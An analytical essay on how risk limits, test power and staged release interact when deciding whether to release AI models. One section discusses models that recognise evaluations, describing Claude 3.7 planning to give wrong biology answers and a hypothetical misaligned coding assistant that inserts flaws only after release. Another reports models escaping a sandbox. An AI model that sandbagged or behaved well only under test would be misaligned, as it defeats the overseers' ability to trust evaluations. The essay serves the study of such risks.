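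Finally, the theorem assumes that the developer has definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it fails for people with imprecise probabilities, such as a developer that holds two rival views about how many models are dangerous and acts on the worse one. Whether information can have negative value for such people depends largely on how they plan ahead. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a cautious rule that scores each whole plan by its lowest expected value on any admissible view. Under that rule, perfect information never has a negative value, because a plan that ignores the information is still available.

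### When a limit makes a free test unwelcome

Suppose the developer maximises benefit under a 1% risk limit instead of weighing harm. With a 2% prior and no test, releasing the model carries a risk of exactly 1.0%. Only one outcome is possible without a test, so the limit on total risk and the limit on risk after each outcome are the same, and both allow release.

If the developer runs the test, it raises an alarm 5.5% of the time, and the per-outcome limit then blocks release. Expected benefit therefore falls from 1 to 0.945. Total risk also falls, from 1.0% to 0.2%, but this doesn't count in the test's favor because 1.0% was already acceptable. A developer that counts only benefit will therefore refuse to run a free test that would prevent four fifths of the expected harm.

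Under the ex ante limit, the test does not make the developer worse off here. The developer may release the model whatever the result, so it ignores the result.

A free test cannot reduce the benefit available under an ex ante limit, for much the same reason Good gave. Any plan the developer could have followed without the test is still available with it, at the same benefit and total risk. This holds only if the developer chooses its plan before the test and keeps to it. If it recalculates after an alarm, its limit becomes a per-outcome limit, and the test can again reduce the available benefit.

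The next table gives the value of the same test for different priors. The first two columns count releases per 100 models, with a 1% ceiling and with lotteries allowed. The last column gives expected utility per 100 models, with no risk limit and a utility of −100 for a serious harm.

| Prior | Per-outcome limit: change in releases | Ex ante limit: change in releases | No limit: change in expected utility |
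|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.8 | 0 | +35.2 |
| 2% | −5.5 | 0 | +74.5 |
| 3% | +93.7 | +30.7 | +63.7 |
| 5% | +92.2 | +54.2 | +42.2 |
| 10% | 0 | +68.4 | 0 |

No number in the last column is negative, as Good's theorem requires. The first column jumps between priors of 2% and 3%. With a 3% prior, the risk without a test is 1.5%, so a developer under the per-outcome limit can't release anything until it has a quiet result, and it has a strong reason to run the test. With a 2% prior, it would rather not run the test. The developer usually estimates the prior itself, so it could avoid an inconvenient test by arguing that its models are slightly safer than they are.

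### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s with chance-constrained programming, a method that maximises some benefit while keeping the probability of a bad result below a fixed limit. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which the method assigned a negative value to the partial information from a sample and an even lower value to perfect information (0 > EVSI > EVPI, where EVSI and EVPI are the expected values of sample and perfect information).

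A different test for the running example gives the same ordering. Suppose an audit detects 40% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The prior is 2%, and the developer must keep the risk after each outcome at or below 1%.

| Test | Releases allowed per 10,000 models | Value of the test, counting only benefit | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Audit | 9,920 | −0.008 | 0.6% |
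| Perfect test | 9,800 | −0.020 | 0 |

After a clean audit the risk is about 0.6%, which is within the limit, so the developer can still release and loses only the 80 models that the audit found to be dangerous. A perfect test would find all 200 dangerous models and the developer would lose 200 releases, so it prefers tests that find fewer dangerous models.

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma* (1975). They separated the dilemma into two parts, that perfect information and a sample both have negative value, and that perfect information is worth less than a sample. They also complained that Blau had drawn broad philosophical conclusions about Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics without developing them.

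Ten years later, Jagannathan (1985) took a Bayesian approach in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*. He let the decision maker observe a random sample before choosing, and derived formulas for the sample's value. For chance-constrained problems, he added a utility function, and with it the value of information had its usual properties.

In *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987), LaValle objected that the utility problem isn't equivalent to the constrained problem it replaced. Showing that information behaves well in the utility problem therefore doesn't refute Blau's example in the constrained problem. Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value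 of information within chance-constrained programming.

LaValle's objection seems right, and the running example shows why. With a 2% prior, a developer under a 1% per-outcome limit and one that counts a serious harm as 100 would both release only after a quiet result if they ran the test. But the first values the test at −0.055 and the second at 0.74, so only the second would choose to run it.

### Counting the harm that a test prevents

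The loss appears because harm is in the constraint and not in the objective. After an alarm, the per-outcome limit holds back 552 models in 10,000. The developer's objective includes the lost benefit of all 552 but leaves out the 80 serious harms that releasing them would have caused. The test is worth running, even though it leads to fewer releases, if a serious harm counts for more than 552 / 80, or 6.9, harmless releases, and few people would give it less weight than that.

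Climate economists have worked out this remedy in most detail, because climate targets have the same form. A typical target is a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and economists look for the cheapest policy that meets it. In *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014) point out two faults that this method has when people expect to learn more about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Information can have a negative value, as in Blau's example, and bad news may leave no policy that meets the target.

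An AI developer avoids the second fault as long as it can still withhold the model. If it publishes the weights and then learns the model is dangerous, none of its options meets the limit.

Neubersch and colleagues replace the limit with a price, β, on the risk of overshooting the target, and minimise the cost of cutting emissions plus β times that risk. They set β at the price that would lead to a policy that just meets the original target if nobody expected to learn anything, and keep it there when learning is possible. By this method, for learning dates between 2015 and 2075, information about the climate's response is worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, and it can cut the expected cost of reducing emissions by about a third.

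The same procedure works for the running example. Without a test, a 1% limit allows a release with a benefit of 1 if its risk is at most 1%. A weight of 100 per serious harm gives the same cut-off, so 100 is the calibrated weight, and at that weight the test is worth 0.74. The weight depends on the benefit, so if a release were worth 3, the same limit would imply a weight of 300.

An earlier version of the climate method had a flaw that could carry over to AI. It penalized the probability of passing 2°C but not the size of the overshoot. If bad news made the target too expensive to meet, the best policy was to stop cutting emissions altogether, because further warming added no further penalty. Neubersch and colleagues fixed this with a penalty that grows with the overshoot. A developer that sets a single penalty for "serious harm", however severe, would likewise have no reason to keep the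 harm from getting worse once some was nearly certain.

Some defenders of environmental limits put staying within them ahead of any cost saving, a position known as strong sustainability. *How to formulate climate targets under uncertainty and anticipated future learning* (Schreyer and Held, 2020) distinguishes a strict version, which treats a breach as the worst possible outcome, from a pragmatic version, which tolerates some probability of a breach to avoid excessive cost. Both versions violate expected utility's continuity axiom, which rules out treating any harm as so bad that no probability of it, however small, is worth accepting. Once learning is possible, the pragmatic version also violates the independence axiom, which Hammond derived.

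A 1% limit on AI risk is pragmatic, because anyone who accepts a 1% chance of serious harm for the sake of a release has already traded harm against benefit. It is odd for them to then refuse to count harm when deciding how much a test is worth. People who hold the strict view can consistently refuse, but they would have trouble justifying any release that carries some risk.

It may be possible to use both a price and a limit. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes work by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz, who separate the damages that economists can quantify from those they can't, instead of combining them all into one damage estimate or one precautionary target.

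### Designing a test to fit the limit

A developer that has to run some test may still be able to choose which one. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this kind of choice in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge who interprets the evidence correctly convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate and must report the findings honestly. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Those it incriminates are then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

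In staged release, the developer has the prosecutor's role and the limit has the judge's. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that the developer works under a 1% per-outcome limit. A dangerous model does serious harm half the time, so the limit allows release whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is at most 2%. The developer wants a test that passes as many models as possible. It should pass every safe model, and then as many dangerous ones as the limit allows. If it passes a share q of the dangerous models, the limit requires

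0.10 q / (0.90 + 0.10 q) ≤ 0.02,

which gives q ≤ 18.4%. The developer then releases 91.8% of its models, with a total risk of 0.92%.

| Test | Limit | Dangerous models released, per 10,000 developed | All releases | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Per-outcome | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Designed to fit the limit | Per-outcome | 184 | 9,184 | 0.92% |
| Perfect | Ex ante | 200 | 9,200 | 1.0% |

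The designed test lets the developer release 184 more models than a perfect test would, all of them dangerous, and about 92 of them would do serious harm. This is very close to the result under an ex ante limit, which would let a developer with a perfect test release 200 models it knew to be dangerous. Under the per-outcome limit, the developer has to avoid knowing which models are dangerous, but that makes little difference to the public.

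A real developer couldn't tune a test this precisely, but it could get some of the same effect by trying less hard to make the model misbehave, by slightly raising the score that counts as an alarm, or by recording only "pass" or "fail" instead of a detailed score. A per-outcome limit applies to the average risk of all models with the same recorded outcome. If half the models that pass carry a risk of 1.8% and the other half carry 0.1%, their average risk is 0.95% and the limit allows them all. If the developer had recorded detailed scores, the limit would have stopped the first half.

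A per-outcome limit makes the developer act on what it finds but doesn't make it look for danger, so the limit needs to be paired with a required test of a stated power, which is the probability that the test raises an alarm if the model is dangerous. If the developer releases only when the test raises no alarm, total risk equals the prior probability that the model is dangerous, times the share of dangerous models the test misses, times the 50% chance of harm. With a 10% prior and a required power of 95%, total risk is 0.25%, compared with 0.92% under the test the developer would have designed for itself.

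The requirement should also specify which results count. Suppose a developer runs the original test up to three times and keeps the first quiet result. If the runs are independent, 49% of dangerous models pass instead of 20%. With a 2% prior, the risk after a reported quiet result rises from 0.21% to 0.49%.

### What a clean result can show

The running example assumes a power of 80%. In many AI evaluations, however, the developer gives the model a list of harmful requests and reports how often it complied. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) works out how much a developer can conclude when the model never complied.

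Kaur compares two hypotheses. On the worrying one, the model gives a harmful response to a share p of prompts, and on the reassuring one, to only half that share. If n prompts produce no harmful response, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

When p is small, this factor stays close to 1 unless n is very large, because a clean result is likely under both hypotheses. The table gives Kaur's figures for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, and for the number of prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold.

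| Harm rate p | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

By Kaur's theorem, if a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts and the suspected harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds that the suspicion is right. Yet a model that fails on one in 100,000 requests would fail ten times a day if it answered a million requests daily.

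Clean results do carry information about more common failures. If the worrying hypothesis is a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts its odds about fourteenfold. Even a run with one harmful response would cut them about sevenfold, because the hypothesis predicts about five. A clean run also supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 174 prompts like those, but that claim is too weak to be much use for most catastrophic risks.

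The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, but its assumptions may not fit. The theorem assumes a fixed rule for scoring responses, and a stricter rule that also flags borderline answers would raise p and make the test more informative. The theorem also assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. If each family has 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones. Nobody has measured the true harm rate for the worst categories, such as help with biological weapons, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category falls below the boundary.

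The prompts must also resemble those the model will receive after release. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers' prompts.

Skilled testers can get past the boundary with far fewer trials. Suppose that an expert team breaks 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. A high success rate against dangerous models does not by itself make a good test, because a team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable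 ones cuts the odds by only a third when it fails.

Kaur proposes measuring a test's power with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The developer counts how often the test raises an alarm on that model. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

### Models that recognise the test

A measurement on a reference model can still mislead if the new model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and temporarily cut emissions. Like that software, an AI model wouldn't need desires to behave differently during a test.

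Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. The model inferred that it was being tested and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the test might really be about honesty, and submitted the correct answers. The developer could read this reasoning, but Kovařík and colleagues warn that future models might realise their reasoning can be read and hide it.

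The main example is a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning it would insert security flaws if it could. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw 1% of the time regardless of circumstances, finding no flaw in the tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

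Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant chooses how often to insert flaws, gains only from flaws inserted after release, and can't tell tests from real use. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it would insert about ten flaws after release. An assistant with a clean record now has a 27% chance of being misaligned. Testing is still worth doing here, because it catches most misaligned assistants and forces the rest to behave well nearly all the time.

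If the assistant can always recognise a test, it behaves perfectly until release, and the company learns nothing from the 1,000 clean results about what it will do afterwards. Testing can be just as uninformative if tests never look obviously artificial but real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real. The assistant can then behave well unless it sees such a sign, so it passes every test, however many the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as simple illustrations and warn against applying the numbers to real systems, but the argument about waiting for a sign doesn't depend on exact numbers.

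If models in the running example recognised the test, the alarm rate for dangerous models would be lower. The next table keeps the alarm rate for safe models at 4%.

| Alarm rate for dangerous models | Risk after a quiet result, 2% prior | Risk after a quiet result, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21% | 0.54% |
| 50% | 0.53% | 1.33% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 2.10% |
| 4% | 1.00% | 2.50% |
| 0% | 1.04% | 2.60% |

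With a 5% prior, a 1% per-outcome limit permits release after a quiet result only if the test catches at least 63% of dangerous models. A developer that measured a detection rate of 80% on a reference model would calculate a risk of 0.54% and release. If the true detection rate for the new model were 20%, the actual risk would be 2.1%, and the developer could not discover the mistake from the quiet result.

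If dangerous models set off the alarm 4% of the time, the same rate as safe models, the test is worthless because its result doesn't change the estimated risk. If the rate for dangerous models is 0%, only safe models set off the alarm, so the absence of an alarm slightly raises the estimated risk.

Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave exactly like safe ones. With a 2% prior, the risk after one quiet result is then 0.61% instead of 0.21%. Further quiet results, if they are independent, soon rule out the dangerous models that don't recognise the test, but they can't distinguish the others from safe models. The risk therefore stays above about 0.5%, however many times the developer runs the test. With a 5% prior it stays above 1.3%, so no number of quiet results would bring the true risk within the limit.

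A required test should therefore have its power measured on reference models that developers have trained to behave well whenever they suspect a test. This covers only the ways of recognising a test that the trainers thought of. The developer could also watch the model in limited real use, where there is no artificial setting to recognise. But a model that can tell limited use from broad release could still behave well until broad release, and limited use already exposes real people to whatever the model does.

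## Spreading one limit over several release stages

The running example so far has one harmless test followed by one release. In practice, a developer learns about a model by letting its staff or a few customers use it, and the model can do harm during that use. Testing in a sandbox also carries some risk. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face.

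When a model is released in stages, an ex ante limit has to cover harm during the early stages as well as after broad release. A per-outcome limit has to specify what it caps after each stage, which could be the risk of the next stage alone or the risk of everything the developer still plans to do.

### A three-stage example

Suppose again that 2% of models are dangerous. A dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm during internal use, a 10% chance during a limited release and a 50% chance after a broad release. The developer identifies and withdraws half of the dangerous models during internal use, and half of the remaining dangerous models during the limited release. Safe models never cause serious harm and never look dangerous.

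| Stage | Models in play | Dangerous | Serious harms | Dangerous models withdrawn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 10,000 | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| Limited release | 9,900 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Broad release | 9,850 | 50 | 25 | |

The stage risks are 0.04%, 0.10% and 0.25% of all models, which add up to 0.39%. The risk is 1.0% if the developer releases every model broadly at once. The 0.39% is approximate because it counts a model twice if it causes harm at two stages. If harm and exposure are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 0.36%.

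Staging reduces total risk only because the developer withdraws dangerous models. If the developer learned nothing from the early stages, the stage risks would add up to 0.04 + 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.24%, which is more than the risk of releasing at once. If the first two stages each reveal the same share of the remaining dangerous models, that share has to be at least about 12% for staging to reduce the total. The limited release is worthwhile here because it adds 0.10 percentage points of risk but removes 0.25 points from the broad release.

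Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.3%. If the limit applies only to the next stage, the developer can complete the whole sequence, because no single stage has a risk above about 0.25%. If it applies to everything still planned, the developer can't start, because the plan has a total risk of 0.39%.

### Renewing the limit or dividing it

A limit on the next stage alone is in effect a new limit each time. If it is 1% and the developer makes each of three stages just large enough to reach it, the chance of at least one serious harm is

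1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to its next stage. If a company's reviews each applied a new 1% limit and ignored the risk already taken, every added stage would increase the total risk the company could run. With ten stages, the total could reach 9.6%.

The obvious remedy is to divide one limit among the stages. Sun and colleagues give each language model in their chains its own risk budget, make the budgets in a chain add up to the overall one, and deploy the chain only if every model in it passes. Their guarantee holds even when the results for different models are correlated. *CENTRY* similarly divides an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and model.

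Dividing the limit equally is simple but wasteful. If the overall limit in the three-stage example were 0.39%, each stage would get 0.13%. Internal use and limited release would leave part of their shares unused, while broad release, which brings most of the benefit, would exceed its share. The Lagrange solution gives harm the same weight relative to benefit at every stage, so the allowance goes where it brings the most benefit.

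### Haviv's counterexample

A division of risk that was best at the start may not look best later. Under Bellman's principle, the standard result for decisions over time, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any point the plan leads to. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that this principle can fail when the plan must meet a limit on an expected frequency.

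In Haviv's example, a process runs indefinitely and may spend an expected 12.5% of its time in bad states. At the start, there is a 50% chance that it enters a chain of states where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad ones, with no way out. Otherwise it reaches a point where someone chooses between two actions:

- action a leads to 5% of the time in bad states and earns $10 per step
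- action b leads to 10% of the time in bad states and earns $20 per step

Calculated from the start, the expected share of time in bad states is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% with action a, and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% with action b. Only a meets the 12.5% limit, so a is the optimal plan. But someone who started at the point of choice would take b, because it earns twice as much and its 10% share from that point is within the limit.

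Suppose a release has the same structure but risks a tenth as large. There is a 50% chance that thieves steal the model's weights before release, and a 2% chance of serious harm if they do. If they fail, the developer can release a restricted version with a 0.5% risk or a full version with a 1% risk. Under an ex ante limit of 1.25%, the developer has to choose the restricted version, even after it learns that the thieves failed. The limit still counts the risk from a theft that did not happen, whereas in the running example it let the developer use a safe outcome that did not happen to offset the risk it took.

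Haviv preferred a limit on every sample path, meaning every course that events might take. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) defines such a limit as one that the average cost over time has to meet with probability one. A plan that meets it from the start also meets it from every point the plan can reach, so Haviv's problem cannot arise. But no plan in Haviv's example meets a sample-path limit of 12.5%, because the process ends up in the 20% chain half the time under any plan.

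This kind of limit is also hard to apply to a single release. In a process that runs indefinitely, the share of time spent in bad states settles to a number between 0 and 1, which can be compared with the limit. A single release either causes a serious harm or doesn't, so requiring every possible course of events to stay below 1% would rule out any risk. A usable limit would have to apply to the estimated risk after each result, which makes it a per-outcome limit.

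*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* instead keeps Haviv's plan and changes the limit at each later point. The 20% chain accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, so the limit that remains at the point of choice is

(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05.

Action a is optimal under a 5% limit, so a form of Bellman's principle still holds. The 5% limit is the bound (e − u) / p(x) from the running example, applied to a later decision.

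Like that bound, the adjusted limit becomes very loose after a rare outcome. In another example from the same paper, someone wants to spend at most 30% of the time broke. If they don't win the lottery, their best plan leaves them broke 20% of the time. If they win, the adjusted limit on time spent broke is 10% divided by the chance of winning, plus 20%. When that chance is below one in eight, the limit exceeds 100%, so it permits the winner to squander everything.

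Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, object that a safety guarantee should not change with previous outcomes. Their method chooses action b, but they calculate that b gives a 15% probability of harm measured from the start, which exceeds the 12.5% limit. Since choosing b breaks the original limit, their objection is a reason to give up the limit on total risk.

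*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* ends by suggesting that a limit should cover only what a decision can affect, which would avoid some of this conflict. The choice between a and b would then not have to make up for the 20% chain. In the theft example, the developer would release the full version once the thieves had failed. That seems right for the release decision, but the developer had some control over the theft through its security. It would need a separate limit on its earlier decision about security, or nothing would cap the risk from stolen weights.

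### When the danger is hidden

A developer usually has to infer from imperfect evidence whether its model is dangerous. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study limits under this kind of uncertainty. Their example is a rover that has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A brings a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would do 10 units of damage. Tunnel B is known to be clear. The limit on expected damage is 5 units, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

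If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there rises to 8. The plan that maximises reward under the limit still sends the rover in, because the expected damage was only 5 before the reading. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". In the same way, the developer releases its model after an alarm because it had always planned to.

Their remedy is to require that, after every possible history, the expected damage from steps already taken plus the expected damage from the rest of the plan stays within the original limit. After a report of rocks, the expected damage so far is zero, but tunnel A would add 8, so the rover takes tunnel B. They also prove that if any plan meets these conditions, some optimal plan needs no lotteries. Under an ex ante limit, the optimal plan can require a lottery, such as the 58% lottery in the running example.

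In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected future cost to meet a limit after every history that can occur, regardless of the costs already incurred. One of their motivating cases is a robot that reaches a crowded area. A low expected risk at the start of the day does not mean that the risk to people nearby is low once the robot is there.

The past can still matter under this rule, as a small example from Gan and Mandal shows. A process starts in one of two states with equal probability. The limit on future cost is 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Both lead to the same third state, which has a limit of 1 and offers a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The reward can be taken if the process started under the limit of 1, but not if it started under the limit of 0, because the cost would break that earlier limit.

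This means two AI models with the same estimated risk may need different treatment if their developers made different commitments earlier. A developer can also still be tempted to recalculate. At the third state, the current limit alone would permit the reward, and only the earlier commitment forbids it. Limits on all future risk therefore don't remove the need for something like resolute choice.

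Gan and Mandal find that near-optimal plans are easier to compute when they may depend on history, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Finding even an approximately optimal plan that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known or expected. When the plan may depend on history, their algorithm efficiently finds a near-optimal one, with at most small violations of the limits. With three release stages, a developer could just list the histories.

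### An algorithm for phased release

Software companies already use budgets of this kind to release ordinary updates. According to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), many firms gradually give a new version to more users, a practice inspired by the phases of clinical trials. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) provides an algorithm for choosing how many users get the new version at each stage.

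At every stage, the company randomly gives some users the new version and leaves the rest with the old one. It measures an outcome for each user, and the harm from the release is the total amount by which the new version worsens that outcome for the users who have it. The company wants to reach half of its users quickly, because an even split gives the most precise comparison, but it also wants to limit the total harm along the way.

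1. **Set a budget and a tolerance.** The company chooses the largest total loss it will accept, B, and the probability δ with which it will tolerate exceeding that loss, which Li and colleagues call ruin. In several of their tests, B is 500 points and δ is 5%.

2. **Divide the tolerance among the stages.** Each stage t gets a tolerance Δₜ, the greatest acceptable chance of ruin at that stage if the budget has lasted until then. The chance of getting through every stage is at least the product of the terms 1 − Δₜ, so the company keeps this product at or above 1 − δ. An equal division of 5% over ten stages gives 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51% each. The company can also hold back part of the budget for later stages.

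3. **Update the estimates.** The algorithm assumes that each version has an unknown average effect and that individual results vary around it in a bell curve. With prior mean μ₀, prior variance σ₀² and M results that add up to S and have variance σ², the new estimate of a version's average is

   (μ₀ / σ₀² + S / σ²) / (1 / σ₀² + M / σ²).

In the tests, the prior variance is 100 and the variance of individual results is 10, so after 100 users the prior has a weight of only 0.1%.

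4. **Choose the next share.** The algorithm predicts the total loss at the end of the next stage for any number of users. It has to estimate losses that have already occurred too, because nobody can observe how users of the new version would have fared with the old one. It then picks the largest number of users for which the predicted chance of ruin is at most Δₜ, up to half of those available. With bell curves, this only requires solving a quadratic equation. If no number is small enough, nobody gets the new version at that stage.

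5. **Run the stage and repeat.** The new results go into the next update.

With these settings and 500 users per stage, the formulas give the new version to only 13 users at first, because the company knows almost nothing about it. Suppose the results then match the true averages. If the new version is better by one point per user, the second stage gives it to 250 users, the maximum. If it is worse by one point, the second stage still gives it to about 140 users. A loss of one point for each of them is well within the budget of 500.

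Li and colleagues simulated ten-stage releases 5,000 times under each of several assumptions. With a tolerance of 5%, ruin occurred in 1.22% of runs when results followed a bell curve. The rate was between 1.24% and 1.52% when results were yes-or-no, had more extreme values, or were correlated between the two versions. But when the new version got steadily worse with each stage, ruin occurred in 18.28% of runs, because the algorithm kept predicting the next stage from earlier, better results.

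They also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual data were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set an explicit risk budget, but their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it held back part of the budget for later stages. In another simulation, where the new version was harmful at first and then improved, holding back budget led to a faster release because more of it remained when the results became good. A developer that expects to repair its model between stages has the same reason to hold back some of its risk budget.

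### What carries over to AI release

The division of the tolerance applies directly to AI release. It depends only on the chance of getting through each stage, so it works for serious harms as well as for small losses. For small limits, Li and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same result as simple division. A 1% limit over three stages becomes 0.334% per stage by the formula and 0.333% by division. Using each stage's results to set the size of the next one is also useful, since a developer can often admit more users instead of choosing between everybody and nobody.

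The budget itself is much harder to apply to AI releases. The losses Li and colleagues consider are small, frequent and measurable, so a company can find out that it has used a third of its budget and slow down. A single serious harm would use up an AI developer's whole budget, and until then the developer would have recorded no loss. Suppose a model causes an average of one serious harm for every ten million users. A limited release to 10,000 people has a 0.1% chance of revealing this risk, while a broad release to ten million has a 63% chance of causing at least one such harm. The developer therefore has to look for warning signs, such as attempted misuse or a model exceeding its permissions, and judge how strongly they indicate danger.

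Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues assume one user's result doesn't depend on which version another user has. If a customer uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the victims may include people who have never used the model, so comparing users with non-users would miss some of the harm.

The most worrying failure for AI is the one in the simulation where the new version got steadily worse, because conditions usually get more dangerous from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing during research and more on the model's own alignment once it has wider access. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), explains that at the internal stage OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk. Good behaviour in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence about what the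 model will do with that access. If the model can recognise when its use is limited, the estimates would be even more misleading.

Li and colleagues' algorithm also assumes that the company can stop. This is increasingly true for research models at OpenAI. IT之家 reports that the company has built a system that can halt further output within 35 seconds of an order. But once weights are public, setting the next share of users to zero has no effect.

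### Three ways to keep accounts

The choice of accounting rule makes little difference in the three-stage example because the early stages carry so little risk. Suppose instead that 6% of models are dangerous, and that internal use and limited release each raise an alarm for half of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The chances of harm at each stage stay the same. Internal use then carries a risk of 0.12%. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 3.4%, and if it raises one, the chance rises to 24%.

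The developer could keep accounts in three ways:

- **One budget carried forward:** the risk taken so far plus the risk still planned must be at most 1%, as in Ho and colleagues' rule.
- **A fresh limit per stage:** the next stage may carry a risk of up to 1%, whatever happened before.
- **Both together:** the 1% budget applies, and no stage may carry a risk above 0.5%. The ceiling per stage has to be lower than the budget, or it would add nothing.

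The table assumes that risk is proportional to the number of users and that the developer can make a stage smaller. Each stage counts against the budget at the risk estimated when that stage began.

| Results so far | Next stage | Risk at full size | Budget carried forward | Fresh limit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet internal use | Limited release | 0.34% | Full size | Full size | Full size |
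| Quiet internal use and limited release | Broad release | 0.97% | 56% of full size | Full size | 52% of full size |
| Alarm during internal use | Limited release | 2.4% | 36% of full size | 41% of full size | 21% of full size |

After an alarm, all three rules forbid a full-size limited release, and if the developer can't make the stage smaller, they forbid any limited release. An ex ante limit averaged over the whole plan would allow the full-size release, because the plan's total risk would still be below 1%. Going ahead regardless of what internal use reveals adds 0.6 percentage points, for a total of 0.72%.

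The rules differ most after good results. Under the fresh limit, the developer can proceed to a full broad release after two stages without an alarm, even though its estimated risks across the stages add up to 1.43%. If it follows this rule for every model and withdraws those that set off an alarm, about 117 serious harms occur per 10,000 models. A regulator that meant to allow at most 100 would have to count the risk from every stage toward the limit.

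But a carried-forward budget is open to Tarsney's objection to lifetime risk budgets. If two developers have equally dangerous models now, the one that took greater risks during internal use has to make a smaller release. And a developer that uses up its budget on a limited release after an alarm can never release more widely, even if later evidence shows that the alarm was almost certainly false.

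Gan and Mandal's limit applies to all future risk, so it avoids penalising past risks. Applied before internal use, it also prevents the total from growing with the number of stages, because the calculation includes every later stage. The full plan here has a risk of 1.17%, so the developer would have to plan a smaller broad release. After two quiet results, however, only the 0.97% risk of the broad release remains, and a fresh calculation would permit it at full size. The developer could also get around the limit from the start by presenting internal use as a complete project and adding the public release later. To keep the total within 1%, a regulator would have to require a plan that covers every stage through broad release and hold the developer to the planned size even when the early results are good.

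## What release policies and laws require

Four questions help to identify the limit that a release policy sets:

- **Quantity:** does it cap a probability of harm, an expected amount of harm, or what the model can do?
- **Information:** does the estimate use only what the developer knew when it made its plan, or also the latest test result?
- **Unit:** does the cap cover one model, one release stage, a year of releases, or the whole industry?
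- **Response:** what must the developer do after an alarming result?

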